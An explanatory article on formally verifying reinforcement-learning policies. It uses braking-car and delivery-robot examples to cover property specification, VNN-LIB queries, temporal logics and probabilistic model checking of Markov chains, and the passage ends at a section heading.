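# Formal verification of learned policies: forbidden actions, robustness to perturbations, and stability

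## What a learned policy is and what a proof about it says

A learned policy is a rule for choosing actions. An engineer sets a goal, and a training procedure searches for a rule that scores well on it. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Verification* (Landers and Doryab, 2023) lists robot control, autonomous driving and the design of medical treatments among the uses of learned policies. Formal verification of a policy means proving that it has a stated property in every case in a given set, or finding a case where it fails. The property might be that a car never coasts when an obstacle is close, that a small sensor error never changes the chosen action, or that a robot always returns to its upright position after a push.

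### States, actions and rewards

The usual setting is the Markov decision process, a model of sequential decisions. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability P(s, a, s′) that action a in state s leads to state s′, and a reward R(s, a), a number for how good the immediate result is. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the next state depends only on the present state and action. For a car approaching a stopped obstacle, the state could be the distance to the obstacle and the car's speed, and the actions could be braking and coasting. The reward could be a small gain for each metre of progress and a large loss for a collision.

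A policy assigns to each state an action or, more generally, a probability for each action. Reinforcement learning searches by trial and error for a policy that maximises the expected value of the return, r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …, where the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, reduces the weight of later rewards. Many methods estimate an action value q(s, a), the expected return after taking action a in state s and following the policy from then on. The policy then takes the action with the highest value in each state.

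This procedure contains no rule like "never coast within 20 metres". The penalty for a collision encourages safe behaviour, but training maximises an average, and a policy can have a high average while acting disastrously in a few states that training rarely visited.

### Tables and networks

If there are few states, the policy fits in a table with one entry per state. Most problems have too many states for this. Landers and Doryab put the number for computer Go at about 10¹⁷⁰, and most robots have a continuous state space, which no table could list. A neural network replaces the table with a formula.

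The aircraft collision-avoidance system ACAS Xu, a standard test case in this field, has existed as both a table and a set of neural networks. Its designers used Markov decision processes to compute a large table of turn advisories for unmanned aircraft, and the networks then compressed that table by a factor of 1,000 (Bak and Tran, 2022, *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*).

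A network processes its input in layers. Each unit takes a weighted sum of the numbers from the layer before, adds a constant, and applies a simple nonlinear function. A common choice is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), max(0, x), which leaves a positive number unchanged (the unit is active) and turns a negative one into zero (the unit is inactive). As long as no unit switches between active and inactive, the network is a linear formula. Each switch changes the formula, so the network as a whole is made up of linear pieces. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) studied ACAS Xu networks with 300 ReLUs each, which allows up to 2³⁰⁰ (about 2 × 10⁹⁰) patterns of active and inactive units. The last layer typically gives one score per action, and the policy takes the action with the highest score.

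Two units are enough for a braking policy that a reader can check by hand. Write d for the distance to the obstacle in metres, and let

- score for braking = max(0, 20 − d)
- score for coasting = max(0, d − 20)

with ties going to braking. Beyond 20 metres the car coasts; at 20 metres or less it brakes. The rule ignores speed. That is a serious defect, and one that training on nothing but slow traffic could easily produce.

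### Why testing cannot settle the matter

Testing a policy by running it many times finds plenty of faults, but it cannot establish a claim about every state. This is partly because a network's inputs are real numbers, so the set of possible inputs is effectively infinite, as *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (Liu, Strong and colleagues, 2019) notes. Even a million test points leave gaps between them, and the network may behave differently inside a gap than at its edges.

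Policies pose a further problem for testing because their actions change the states that come next, whereas an image classifier's mistake on one picture doesn't change the next picture. The states reached in a test therefore depend on the policy being tested. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) warns that small errors can compound in this way and that a violation may appear only after a long run. Retraining makes the problem worse because the new policy may reach states that the old one never did, which the old tests don't cover.

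*Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (Prebet, Teuber and Platzer, 2025) shows that a network can pass every test and still make unsafe choices. The paper's networks were trained to drive a simulated car behind another on a highway by braking, idling or accelerating. One network had no crashes in 1,000 test starts, but a verifier then found 11,059 regions of states in which its choice broke the safety condition. Simulations from these counterexamples produced 4,852 crashes in the simulator's default setting. Some of those crashes were artefacts of the simulator's time step, so the count is not exact.

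### The parts of a claim

A full claim about a policy has up to four parts. For the braking car they are:

- **Policy:** the exact network, here the two units above.
- **Precondition:** the set of inputs the claim covers, here every distance from 0 to 20 metres and every speed from 0 to 30 metres per second.
- **Property:** what must be true for all of them, here that the car does not coast.
- **Environment model:** the equations or probabilities that give the next state after an action. A claim about a single decision does without it.

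Liu and colleagues write the single-decision version as x ∈ X ⇒ f(x) ∈ Y, meaning that if the input lies in the set X, the network's output lies in the set Y. For the braking car, if d ≤ 20, then d − 20 is zero or negative, so the coasting score is 0. The braking score is never below 0 and ties go to braking, so the car brakes. This proof covers infinitely many states. For real systems, translating a plain-language requirement into a precise X and Y takes more care, and formal property languages exist for this purpose.

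The environment model needs as much checking as the network. Prebet and colleagues found that "brake", in the default configuration of their simulator, only lowered the target speed by one notch. A car travelling at 10 with a target of 20 would "brake" to a target of 15 and speed up. A proof that the network always selects "brake" near an obstacle would have been correct there, but it would not have shown that the car slows down. When the model includes randomness, requiring that no run ever fails would rule out a system with even a tiny chance of failure, which is why *Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers* (2021) works with probabilities of failure for aircraft collision avoidance.

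### What a verifier can answer

A verifier is a program that takes such a claim and looks for an exception to it, which is an input in the precondition whose output breaks the property. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) explains that the field's annual competition follows this convention. "Unsatisfiable" therefore means that no such input exists and the property holds. If there is one, it is a counterexample, and anybody can confirm it by running the network on it. A tool answers "unknown" when it runs out of time or its approximations are too coarse to decide.

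A verifier is sound if the property holds whenever the verifier answers "holds". It is complete if, given enough time, it always correctly answers "holds" or "violated". Soundness is essential because an unsound verifier can certify a dangerous policy. Soundness alone does not make a verifier useful, since one that always answers "unknown" is also sound.

Developers often give up completeness for speed. A fast method may compute a set that contains every output a network can produce, and possibly others. If everything in the set is acceptable, the property holds. If something in it is unacceptable, the result is inconclusive, because the network may never produce that output. The competition's scoring reflects the same priorities, with 10 points for a correct answer and a 150-point penalty for a wrong one. When two tools disagree, the tool that reports a violation must produce a valid counterexample.

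The idea of checking every case predates these tools. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) describes model checking as a central technique for verifying programs. Model checking explores every execution of a finite model and either confirms the property or returns an execution that violates it. Similar checks were long impractical for neural networks, and the dedicated tools before 2017 handled perhaps 10 to 20 hidden units. In 2017, Huang and colleagues published a framework that, according to *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018), is guaranteed to find a misclassification near a given input if one exists. The same year, Katz and colleagues used their Reluplex algorithm to prove properties of the 300-unit ACAS Xu networks. The competition has run every year since 2020.

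### One decision, a fixed time, or all time

The two-line proof about the braking car covers only one decision, not what happens afterwards. *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time* (ArjomandBigdeli, Mata and Bak, 2024) distinguishes such open-loop proofs from closed-loop proofs, which are about the policy and the environment model running together. In a closed loop, the action changes the state, and the new state is the policy's next input. A closed-loop proof may cover a fixed stretch of time or all time.

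The braking car can satisfy the one-decision property at every step and still hit the obstacle. In the equations from the emergency-braking benchmark in *Closing the Loop* (2026), each step lasts δ = 0.05 seconds, the distance d becomes d − vδ, and the speed v becomes v − aδ. Suppose braking gives a = 6 metres per second squared, coasting gives a = 0, and the car starts 60 metres from the obstacle at 20 metres per second (72 kilometres per hour). It coasts for two seconds, reaches the 20-metre mark, and brakes as the property requires, but stopping from that speed takes about 34 metres. The car hits the obstacle within 3.25 seconds of starting, still travelling at more than 12 metres per second.

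A claim of "no collision within 3 seconds" from the same start would be true, because the car is still almost 3 metres short at that moment, but the car would crash afterwards. A tester who tried only speeds up to 15 metres per second from 60 metres would never see a crash, because from those speeds the car stops just in time.

Katz and colleagues proved properties of single decisions by the ACAS Xu networks, including that they never issue "clear of conflict", the advisory to carry on as before, when an intruder is sufficiently close and on a collision course. Bak and Tran then analysed the closed loop, assuming perfect sensors, instant compliance with every advisory, and an intruder flying straight at constant speed. Even under these favourable conditions, they found collisions. They could prove safety only with tighter limits on the aircraft's own speed, and only for a version of the system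 that rounds its inputs to a grid.

Closed-loop proofs also take more computation. According to Landers and Doryab, checking t consecutive decisions of a network with n units is equivalent to checking one network with t·n units. The worst case, already exponential because the one-decision problem is NP-complete, grows from 2ⁿ to 2ᵗⁿ. Three seconds of driving at the benchmark's step length is 60 decisions. ArjomandBigdeli and colleagues point out that a controller that acts more often usually controls better, but the methods they reviewed can prove it safe only over a smaller region. Those methods estimate the reachable set, meaning all the states the loop could be in, and the error in the estimate grows with every step.

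A proof for all time cannot check the steps one by one, because there is no last step. It needs a condition that stays true once it is true. For the car, a candidate is d > S(v), where d is the distance left and S(v) is the distance the car covers while braking from speed v to a standstill. We then change the policy so that it coasts only if d would still exceed S(v) after one more step of coasting.

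- If the car coasts, the new rule has already ensured that the condition holds after the step.
- If the car brakes, the step uses up vδ of the distance and the same vδ of the stopping distance, so the condition holds again.

The distance therefore exceeds the stopping distance at every later step, however long the drive. Prebet and colleagues prove a theorem of this kind for a car following another car, with reaction times and braking forces that vary within bounds. Their precondition excludes starting states from which a crash is unavoidable.

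Given such a theorem, the only thing left to prove about the network is that, when the current state satisfies the condition, the network never chooses an action that breaks it. This is a claim about one decision, so one-decision verifiers can help prove claims about many decisions, provided somebody has first found the right condition.

Verification starts with writing the property in a form that a program can check. Exhaustive methods suit a policy over finitely many states, but a neural policy needs a verifier. The verifier is first applied to single decisions, to check for forbidden actions and the effects of disturbed inputs. Proving safety over many steps, or stability (whether the system settles at its target state), also requires a model of the environment. Some checks will fail or never finish, and the engineer then has to repair the policy, restrict it or narrow the claim. The resulting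 claim has definite parts that an outsider can judge.

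## Writing the property so that it can be checked

An engineer's requirement usually starts as a sentence, such as "the car must not accelerate when an obstacle is close". A verifier needs a number for "close", a range of speeds, and a definition of "accelerate" in terms of the network's outputs. The table gives formulas for seven common requirements. In it, π(x) is the policy's action at input x, s₀ is a starting state from a set X₀, and sₜ is the state after t steps.

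| Requirement | Formula | Needed besides the policy |
|---|---|---|
| The car never accelerates in region X | for all x in X: π(x) ≠ accelerate | the region X |
| Sensor noise up to ε does not change the action at x₀ | for all x with ‖x − x₀‖ ≤ ε: π(x) = π(x₀) | a reference input x₀, a noise limit ε, a measure of distance |
| A nearer obstacle never lowers the braking score | for all v and all d′ ≤ d: brake(d′, v) ≥ brake(d, v) | ranges for d and v, a second copy of the network |
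| The car never reaches an unsafe state | for all s₀ in X₀ and all t ≥ 0: sₜ is not in Unsafe | an environment model, X₀, the unsafe set |
| The car reaches its goal within T steps | for all s₀ in X₀ there is a t ≤ T: sₜ is in Goal | an environment model, X₀, the goal set, the deadline T |
| The car converges to a target state s* | for all s₀ in X₀: sₜ → s* as t → ∞ | an environment model, X₀, the target |
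| The probability of failure within T steps is at most p | for all s₀ in X₀: P(sₜ is in Unsafe for some t ≤ T) ≤ p | an environment model with probabilities, X₀, the unsafe set, T and p |

Two formulas for the same sentence can give different results. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues, 2025) defines robustness as a limit δ on how far the outputs move under a small perturbation. The table instead requires the action to stay the same. The two-unit braking policy from the previous section scores braking as max(0, 20 − d) and coasting as max(0, d − 20). Between 20.1 and 19.9 metres, each score moves by only 0.1, but the action changes from coasting to braking. Between 10 and 5 metres, the braking score moves by 5, but the action stays the same. For a policy with a few discrete actions, the engineer usually means the version about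 actions.

### Requirements about time

Formulas full of "for all t" and "there is a t" become hard to read once requirements combine. Linear temporal logic (LTL) replaces them with operators: G for "at every moment from now on", F for "now or at some later moment", X for "at the next moment" and U for "until". Manganaris and colleagues give the example of an office robot, whose requirements include

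G(busy ⇒ ¬inside) ∧ F breakroom

A property might require that the robot is never inside the conference room while the room is busy, and that it visits the break room at least once. "Busy", "inside" and "break room" are atomic propositions, which are either true or false in a given state, and someone has to supply the rule that decides which. Operators can also be nested, as in G F office, which requires the robot to keep coming back to the office forever.

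The survey prints the conference-room part without the brackets, so under the usual reading G applies only to "busy". That formula would only forbid the robot from starting inside a room that stays busy forever, and the robot could still enter a minute later.

LTL can count steps but can't express how much time passes between them. Signal temporal logic, an extension for continuous signals, attaches a time interval to each operator, so F[0,10] parked means "parked within ten seconds". Its propositions compare a quantity with a threshold, such as distance ≥ 5, and it also provides a number for the margin by which a run satisfies or violates the formula.

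A system satisfies an LTL formula only if every possible run does. For systems with random events, probabilistic computation tree logic (PCTL) puts a limit on a probability instead:

P<0.001 [ F≤60 crash ]

A property can limit the probability of an event, for example "from the present state, the probability of a crash within 60 steps is below one in a thousand." Even a property that holds with probability 1 may not hold on every possible run. If a fair coin is tossed forever, it eventually shows heads with probability 1, although an endless run of tails is possible.

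### A complete query

Most verifiers for single decisions take their input in the VNN-LIB format. Demarchi, Guidotti and colleagues (2023), in *Supporting Standardization of Neural Networks Verification with VNN-LIB and CoCoNet*, describe it as a pair of files. One contains the network in ONNX, a common exchange format for trained models, and the other lists constraints on the network's inputs and outputs. The format has no temporal operators, so checking a requirement that spans many steps means either reducing it to single decisions first or using a different tool.

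Give the braking car a third action, accelerate, and a network with two inputs and three scores. The car must never accelerate within 20 metres of an obstacle at any speed up to 30 metres per second. In VNN-LIB 1.0 the whole query is:

```
; X_0 = distance (m), X_1 = speed (m/s)
(declare-const X_0 Real)
(declare-const X_1 Real)
; scores: Y_0 = brake, Y_1 = coast, Y_2 = accelerate
(declare-const Y_0 Real)
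(declare-const Y_1 Real)
(declare-const Y_2 Real)

; precondition
(assert (>= X_0 0.0))
(assert (<= X_0 20.0))
(assert (>= X_1 0.0))
(assert (<= X_1 30.0))

; violation: accelerate scores at least as high as the others
(assert (>= Y_2 Y_0))
(assert (>= Y_2 Y_1))
```

Each operator comes before the values it compares, so `(>= Y_2 Y_0)` means Y₂ ≥ Y₀. The verifier searches for an input that satisfies all six assertions, which here means a distance and a speed at which accelerate has the highest score or ties for it. If there is none, the car never accelerates in the region.

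The query is the negation of the requirement. Cordeiro and colleagues point out that the format can only express queries about whether a solution exists, so users have to negate a "for all" property by hand. "For every input in X, the output is acceptable" becomes "some input in X has an unacceptable output". The negation changes the condition on the outputs but not the precondition.

That flip is where "or" conditions come from. The grammar that Roy, Antony and colleagues (2026), in *VNN-LIB 2.0*, set out has "and" and "or" but no "not", so the writer has to push the negation down to the individual comparisons. Each ≤ becomes >, and each "and" changes places with "or". "Accelerate is never chosen" means that braking or coasting scores higher, and its negation is the pair of conditions above, joined by "and". "The car always brakes" means that braking beats coasting and also beats accelerating.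 Its negation needs an "or":

```
(assert (or (>= Y_1 Y_0) (>= Y_2 Y_0)))
```

Two separate assertions would be a serious mistake here, because together they match only inputs for which coasting and accelerating both score at least as high as braking. A network that wrongly ranks coasting first and accelerating last would pass. Robustness queries have the same "or" form, since the property fails if any other action overtakes the original one. Two-sided limits also need an "or". If acceleration must stay between −3 and 1, a violation is a value below −3 or above 1.

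Some requirements cannot be written in this form. *Compiling High-Level Neural Network Specifications into VNN-LIB Queries* (Daggitt, Kokke and Atkey, 2024) presents a program that negates the property automatically, but the program cannot accept a specification that alternates "for all" and "there is", such as "for every distance there is some speed at which the car coasts".

### Ties

The ≥ signs in the query count a tie as a violation. This is the right choice if nobody knows how the deployed code breaks ties, because an "unsatisfiable" answer then rules out accelerating under any tie-breaking rule.

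In the two-unit braking policy, the choice between ≥ and > changes the verifier's result. At exactly 20 metres both scores are 0, and the car correctly brakes because ties go to braking. But the query "coasting scores at least as high as braking" has a solution at d = 20, so a verifier would report a violation that the car never commits. With a strict >, the query has no solution between 0 and 20 metres, which is correct for this car. If ties went to coasting, the strict query would still have no solution, and the proof would miss a real failure at 20 metres.

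The exact rule is to use ≥ against every rival action that the forbidden action beats in a tie, and > against every rival that it loses to in a tie. Many software libraries pick the first of several equal scores, so the order in which the actions are listed can determine which one wins. Rounding in computer arithmetic also makes the boundary inexact, so the 2026 competition put counterexamples that meet the output conditions only to within 0.0001 in a separate category.

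### Good outputs or bad outputs

Publications differ on whether the output condition describes good or bad behaviour. It describes bad behaviour in competition queries, whereas Demarchi and colleagues define it as the safe zone. *Advancing Neural Network Verification through Hierarchical Safety Abstract Interpretation* (2025) allows either, calling it the "desired (or undesired) outcome".

The survey by Marzari and colleagues mixes the two. Under its definition, the output set is unsafe, and any output inside it is a violation. Its example is a robot facing an obstacle, with y₀ as the score for driving forward and y₁ and y₂ as the scores for turning. But the output set it gives, max(y₁, y₂) > y₀, is the safe condition. A competition tool given this query would report a violation if it found any state in which the robot turns away, so only a policy that drove at the obstacle in every state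 of the region would pass.

It is safest to write down both the property and the query. The property has the form used by Liu and colleagues, x ∈ X ⇒ f(x) ∈ Y, where Y is the set of allowed outputs. The query describes a violation of the property. A quick test catches most reversals. An input and a set of scores that plainly violate the property should satisfy every assertion in the query.

The direction of the scores needs the same care. The ACAS Xu aircraft networks select the action with the lowest score, so in the documentation of CAISAR, a verification platform, "never clear of conflict" is written as "the score for clear of conflict is not minimal". Numbers can also get mixed up. In the cruise-control example of Demarchi and colleagues, the formula limits acceleration to between −3 and 1, but the sentence explaining it gives −1 to 3. The first range allows hard braking and gentle acceleration,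 while the second allows the reverse, and a verifier will check whichever range is in the file.

### What VNN-LIB 2.0 adds

Version 1.0 of VNN-LIB never had an official grammar, and Roy and colleagues report that developers of different tools ended up with incompatible dialects. *Release of Version 2.0 of VNN-LIB standard* (Daggitt, 2025) announced a replacement in December 2025. At the 2026 competition, every benchmark in the main track had a version in the new format, although some tools fell back on the old files when they encountered something they did not recognise.

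The new standard has a formal grammar and a precise definition of what a query means, which its designers checked with the proof assistant Agda. Networks normally run in floating-point arithmetic, which rounds, but many verifiers reason about exact real numbers, so their proofs may not hold for the program that actually runs. In version 2.0, whoever writes a query must declare a type for each input and output. The type `float32` means 32-bit machine arithmetic, while `real` explicitly allows the verifier to ignore rounding, so a reader can at least see that the proof does not cover it.

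Ladner and colleagues also list nonlinear operations among the additions. The grammar allows products of variables but not functions such as sine. Products are enough to describe a stopping distance. The car from the previous section, for example, has to brake at once when roughly 12d ≤ v² + 0.9v, because one more step of coasting would leave too little room. A tool may still be unable to decide this condition. Daggitt and colleagues say that verifiers that support nonlinear constraints are rare, so the standard defines sublanguages and a way for each tool to report which ones it accepts.

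Several networks can now appear in one query. Relational properties, which compare two runs of a network or two different networks, depend on this. "A nearer obstacle never lowers the braking score" involves the same network at two distances. After a line with the version number, the query reads:

```
(declare-network f
  (declare-input  X real [1,2])
  (declare-output Y real [1,3]))
(declare-network g
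  (equal-to f)
  (declare-input  V real [1,2])
  (declare-output W real [1,3]))

(assert (and (>= V[0,0] 0.0) (<= V[0,0] X[0,0]) (<= X[0,0] 100.0)))
(assert (and (>= X[0,1] 0.0) (<= X[0,1] 30.0)))
(assert (== V[0,1] X[0,1]))
(assert (< W[0,0] Y[0,0]))
```

The line `(equal-to f)` declares that g is the same network as f. V is the situation with the shorter distance, and the speed is the same in both situations. The last assertion describes the violation, which is a lower braking score at the shorter distance. The two-unit policy satisfies the property because 20 − d grows as d shrinks.

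Under version 1.0, people combined two copies of the network in one file. The verifier worked on a file that nobody would deploy, and it could not reuse its results for one copy when analyzing the other. A companion declaration, `isomorphic-to`, covers two networks with the same structure and different weights. An engineer can use it to check whether a retrained policy still agrees with the old one.

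### Requirements with no formula

"Brake if there is a pedestrian ahead" is harder to specify than the rule about 20 metres when the policy's input is a camera image. The precondition has to be the set of all images that contain a pedestrian, and nobody can write that set as conditions on pixel values. Alberti, Bobot and colleagues (2025), in *The CAISAR Platform*, consider such specifications for images and text often impractical and perhaps impossible, and see this as one reason why the field concentrates on robustness. A robustness property needs no definition of a pedestrian because it starts from an existing image, but it covers only small changes to that image, not new images of different pedestrians.

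Splitting the system into two parts makes the property easier to check. One network turns the image into a message such as "pedestrian, 12 metres", and a verifier checks that the policy brakes whenever it receives that message. The proof then depends on the message being correct.

Intentions can't be checked either, for a similar reason. A query constrains numbers, and no number in the network's input or output represents the car's intention to give way. Version 2.0 can refer to values inside a network, but somebody would first have to show that a particular value represents the intention. A query can check behaviour, for example that the car brakes whenever another vehicle has priority, provided the input includes who has priority.

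The specification has to replace "sensible" driving with specific requirements, such as a minimum gap, a maximum deceleration, and no switching between braking and accelerating at every step. A policy can meet all of these requirements and still not drive sensibly. For example, a car that never leaves its parking space satisfies G ¬crash as long as nobody drives into it, so "never reach an unsafe state" usually needs to be combined with "reach the goal by a deadline".

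### Three ways to prove the wrong thing

A sound verifier can still produce a worthless proof if the query is wrong. Suppose an engineer wants a query to cover states with an obstacle within 20 metres, a speed of at least 10 metres per second, and at least five seconds to impact. Each condition is reasonable, but the last two together require the obstacle to be at least 50 metres away, so no state meets all three. The precondition is empty, and the verifier returns "unsatisfiable" for every network. The engineer can catch this by deleting the assertions about the outputs and running the query again. If it still has no solution, the precondition is empty.

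Input scaling can cause subtler errors. Engineers usually train networks on rescaled inputs, and the rescaling happens outside the network file, as Alberti and colleagues note. If the network expects the distance in metres divided by 100, a precondition of 0 to 20 covers real distances up to 2,000 metres, and the verifier will probably find the car accelerating on an open road. That false alarm is easier to recognise than a proof about the wrong distances. For the requirement "no braking between 60 and 100 metres at low speed", the unscaled numbers describe obstacles 6 to 10 kilometres away. The network may well pass there, but the proof doesn't cover obstacles between 60 and 100 metres away.

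With languages such as Vehicle, which Daggitt and colleagues extend, the engineer can write the requirement in physical units, and the conversion to the network's own units is automatic. *Vancomycert* (2026), a case study of a drug-delivery system, includes this rescaling in its specification, so the properties refer to realistic patient values. A precondition that lets a yes-or-no input range from 0 to 1 also admits meaningless values such as 0.97, and a counterexample that uses one may be meaningless too.

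The most dangerous error is choosing a region that leaves out dangerous states, such as "within 20 metres". The two-unit policy brakes everywhere in that region but, as the previous section showed, can still crash, because a fast car has to start braking when it is more than 20 metres away. A better region is d ≤ 2.6v, which is linear and contains every state, up to 30 metres per second, in which the car must brake at once. It is too strict at low speeds, though. At 10 metres per second it requires braking from 26 metres, when the car needs only about 9 to stop.

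Regions built from recorded data have the same weakness. According to *Learning Minimal Neural Specifications* (2024), nearly all existing work specifies behaviour only in small neighbourhoods of reference data points, which cover a tiny part of the input space. A precondition built from recordings without near-collisions will not cover near-collisions.

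## Checking a policy over finitely many states

If a policy acts in finitely many states, a program can visit every one. The same methods then work whether the policy is a table or a neural network, and they can calculate the probability of failure as well as detect forbidden actions.

### Forbidden actions in a table

Suppose the braking car rounds its distance to whole metres, from 0 to 100, and its speed to whole metres per second, from 0 to 30. Its policy is then a table with 101 × 31 = 3,131 entries. To check that the car never accelerates within 20 metres of an obstacle, a program reads the 21 × 31 = 651 entries for that region. If none is "accelerate", the property holds. Otherwise, each "accelerate" entry is a counterexample.

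A bad entry does no harm if the car can never reach that state. To check whether it can, the program starts with the possible starting states, adds every state that the policy's actions can lead to from them, and repeats this with the added states until it finds no new ones. A bad entry for an unreachable state is still worth correcting, because the environment model used to determine which states can follow may be wrong.

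Reading the table cannot show what an action leads to. A fast car can still crash even if every entry obeys the rule, as in the two-unit example.

### The induced Markov chain

Once a policy π has fixed the action in every state of a Markov decision process, only chance decides what happens next. What is left is the induced Markov chain, with transition probabilities

P_π(s, s′) = P(s, π(s), s′)

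If the policy picks its actions at random, the chain's transition probabilities are averages of the probabilities for each action, weighted by how often the policy picks that action. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Suilen, Badings and colleagues, 2024) gives the general definition. A policy with memory needs a larger chain, because each state must also include the contents of the policy's memory.

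Take a delivery robot with four states. In s0 it is on its path, and in s1 it has drifted off. The other two are "goal" (it has delivered the parcel) and "failure" (it has tipped over), and the robot stays in either of them for good. In s1 it could call for help or steer back, and its policy is to steer back. The probabilities for calling for help therefore drop out, which leaves this chain:

| From | to s0 | to s1 | to goal | to failure |
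|---|---|---|---|---|
| s0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0 |
| s1 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.1 |

The robot must fail with a probability of at most 2%, or P≤0.02 [ F failure ] in PCTL.

### Equations for the probability of failure

Let x0 and x1 be the probabilities of ever failing from s0 and s1. After one step, the rest of the run depends only on the new state, so each probability is a weighted average of the probabilities at the successors. Failure has the value 1 and the goal has the value 0:

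- x0 = 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × x1
- x1 = 0.6 × x0 + 0.3 × 0 + 0.1 × 1

Substituting the second equation into the first gives x0 = 0.06 × x0 + 0.01, and therefore

x0 = 0.1 × 0.1 / 0.94 ≈ 1.06%

The probability of failure is within the 2% limit. The direct route to failure has a probability of 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%. The rest of the failure probability comes from runs in which the robot drifts off, returns to its path (a round trip with probability 0.06) and fails later.

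A larger chain has one such equation per state. States that cannot reach failure must be given the value 0 first, because otherwise the equation for the goal would be x = x, which every number satisfies. *Sound Value Iteration* (2018) notes that the system has a unique solution after this kind of preparation.

Gaussian elimination solves the equations exactly, but ten times as many states take about a thousand times as much arithmetic. In the experiments of *Formally Verified Solution Methods for Infinite-Horizon Markov Decision Processes* (2022), the method based on it was practical only for small problems. The usual alternative is value iteration, which starts with 0 for every undecided state and repeatedly inserts the current values into the right-hand sides. For s0 this gives 0, 0.01, 0.01, 0.0106, 0.0106, 0.010636 and so on. The value after n rounds is the probability of failing within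 n steps, so the same calculation handles requirements with a deadline. Value iteration needs exponentially many rounds in the worst case, according to *Convex-Analytic View of Query Selection for Safety Verification of Markov Decision Processes* (2026), but on common benchmarks it often outperforms general-purpose solvers for linear programs.

Value iteration computes failure probabilities by rising from zero, so stopping early always underestimates them. Programs typically stop when the values hardly change from one round to the next. Suppose a machine stays in its present state with probability 0.999999 at each step, and otherwise fails or finishes with equal chances. It fails in half of all runs, but the first round of value iteration gives a failure probability of 0.0000005. A program that stops once the change is below one in a million would therefore report that the machine almost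 never fails. *Sound Value Iteration* notes that such errors also affect practical benchmarks. Newer variants, including interval iteration and sound value iteration, also compute an upper bound and stop only when the two bounds are close.

### When the transition probabilities are uncertain

The 0.1 probability of tipping over in s1 is usually estimated by counting. If the robot tipped over on 10 of 100 visits to s1, a 95% confidence interval for the true probability runs from about 5% to 18%. An interval Markov chain represents this uncertainty by giving each transition probability a lower and an upper limit. A property holds for the chain only if it holds for every choice of probabilities that stays within the limits and adds up to 1 over the transitions out of each state. This checks robustness to errors in the environment model, while errors in the observed state need other methods.

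Suppose the probability p of failing in s1 can be anywhere from 0.05 to 0.2. The chance of returning to s0 stays at 0.6, so the chance of reaching the goal is 0.4 − p. The probability of failure from s0 is then 0.1 × p / 0.94, which ranges from 0.53% to 2.13%. This can exceed the 2% limit, although the estimate of p = 0.1 put it well below that. The limit holds as long as p is at most 0.188. An engineer could try to show that p is that low by collecting more data, or change what the robot does in s1.

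For larger chains, value iteration finds the worst probabilities in each state at every round. Suilen and colleagues describe the procedure for the lowest reward, and finding the highest probability of failure reverses the order. Every successor starts at its lower limit, and the program assigns the remaining probability to the most dangerous successor first, up to its upper limit, and then to the next most dangerous. In s1 the lower limits are 0.6 for returning, 0.2 for the goal and 0.05 for failure. The remaining 0.15 all goes to failure.

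If the chance of returning to s0 were also uncertain, for example between 0.5 and 0.7, and the chance of reaching the goal were at least 0.1, the worst case would again have a 0.2 chance of failure. It would also have a 0.7 chance of returning to s0 and only a 0.1 chance of reaching the goal, because a robot back on its path can still fail later, whereas one at the goal cannot. The worst-case probability of failure overall would then be 2.15%.

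Suilen and colleagues report that the worst case for reachability in interval chains is the same whether the unknown probabilities are constant or change with every visit, as they might with the weather. Connections between the errors in different states do matter. A worn wheel might make s1 more dangerous and another state less so, but an interval chain allows both to be at their worst together. The bound remains valid but may be too pessimistic, and modelling such connections exactly can make evaluating a policy NP-hard.

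Small errors in the probabilities can matter more than the choice of policy. *Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm* (Volk, Heck and colleagues, 2026) analyses a children's board game in which players roll a die to collect fruit before a raven arrives. With a fair die, the best policy wins with probability 0.63. If each face may have any probability from 5/36 to 7/36 instead of exactly 6/36, the highest probability of winning that a policy can guarantee drops to 0.43. With the most favourable die in that range, the best policy wins with probability 0.80.

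Limits estimated from data can also be wrong. A 95% confidence interval excludes the true transition probability about one time in 20, so a chain with many estimated transitions will probably have some wrong intervals. The proof holds only if every interval contains the true probability.

### Stability in a finite chain

For a finite chain, stability means that the chain reaches a target set with probability one and stays there. Whether this happens depends on the chain's closed classes, which are sets of states in which every state can reach every other and no transition leads out. The delivery robot's chain has two closed classes, {goal} and {failure}.

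Every finite chain ends up in a closed class with probability one. Each state has a path into such a class. Since there are finitely many states, we can choose a number of steps n and a probability q > 0 so that, from any state, the chain enters a closed class within n steps with probability at least q. The probability that it is still outside after k × n steps is at most (1 − q)ᵏ, which shrinks to zero as k grows. Once inside, the chain keeps visiting every state of the class. A policy is therefore stable exactly when every closed class the chain can reach lies entirely inside the target set.

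The delivery robot is not stable with the goal as its target, because it can also reach {failure}. Suppose a wider base makes tipping over impossible and the robot returns to its path with probability 0.7 instead of 0.6. Then {goal} is the only closed class, and the robot delivers its parcel with probability one. The average time to delivery comes from equations like the ones above, e0 = 1 + 0.1 × e1 and e1 = 1 + 0.7 × e0, so the robot needs about 1.18 steps on average.

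Finding the closed classes requires only a list of the transitions with non-zero probability, and no arithmetic. *Probabilistic Model Checking and Autonomy* (2021) describes a graph analysis of this kind for Markov decision processes. The analysis finds the states where a property has probability 0 or 1, and the maximal end components, which are the counterpart of closed classes before a policy is chosen.

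Errors in the model therefore leave the stability result unchanged as long as no transition appears or disappears. An interval that includes zero can change the result. Suppose that, after a delivery, the robot sets out again from s0 with a probability between 0 and 0.001 at each step. At 0, the goal is closed and the probability of failure is still 1.06%. At 0.001, {failure} is the only closed class, so the robot eventually tips over with probability one, after about 93,000 steps on average. Suilen and colleagues exclude such intervals from their definition. *Automata-Theoretic Verification of Interval Markov Decision Processes* (2026) allows them and shows that some constructions that are correct for ordinary decision processes can fail when an interval includes zero.

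### PRISM, Storm and the number of states

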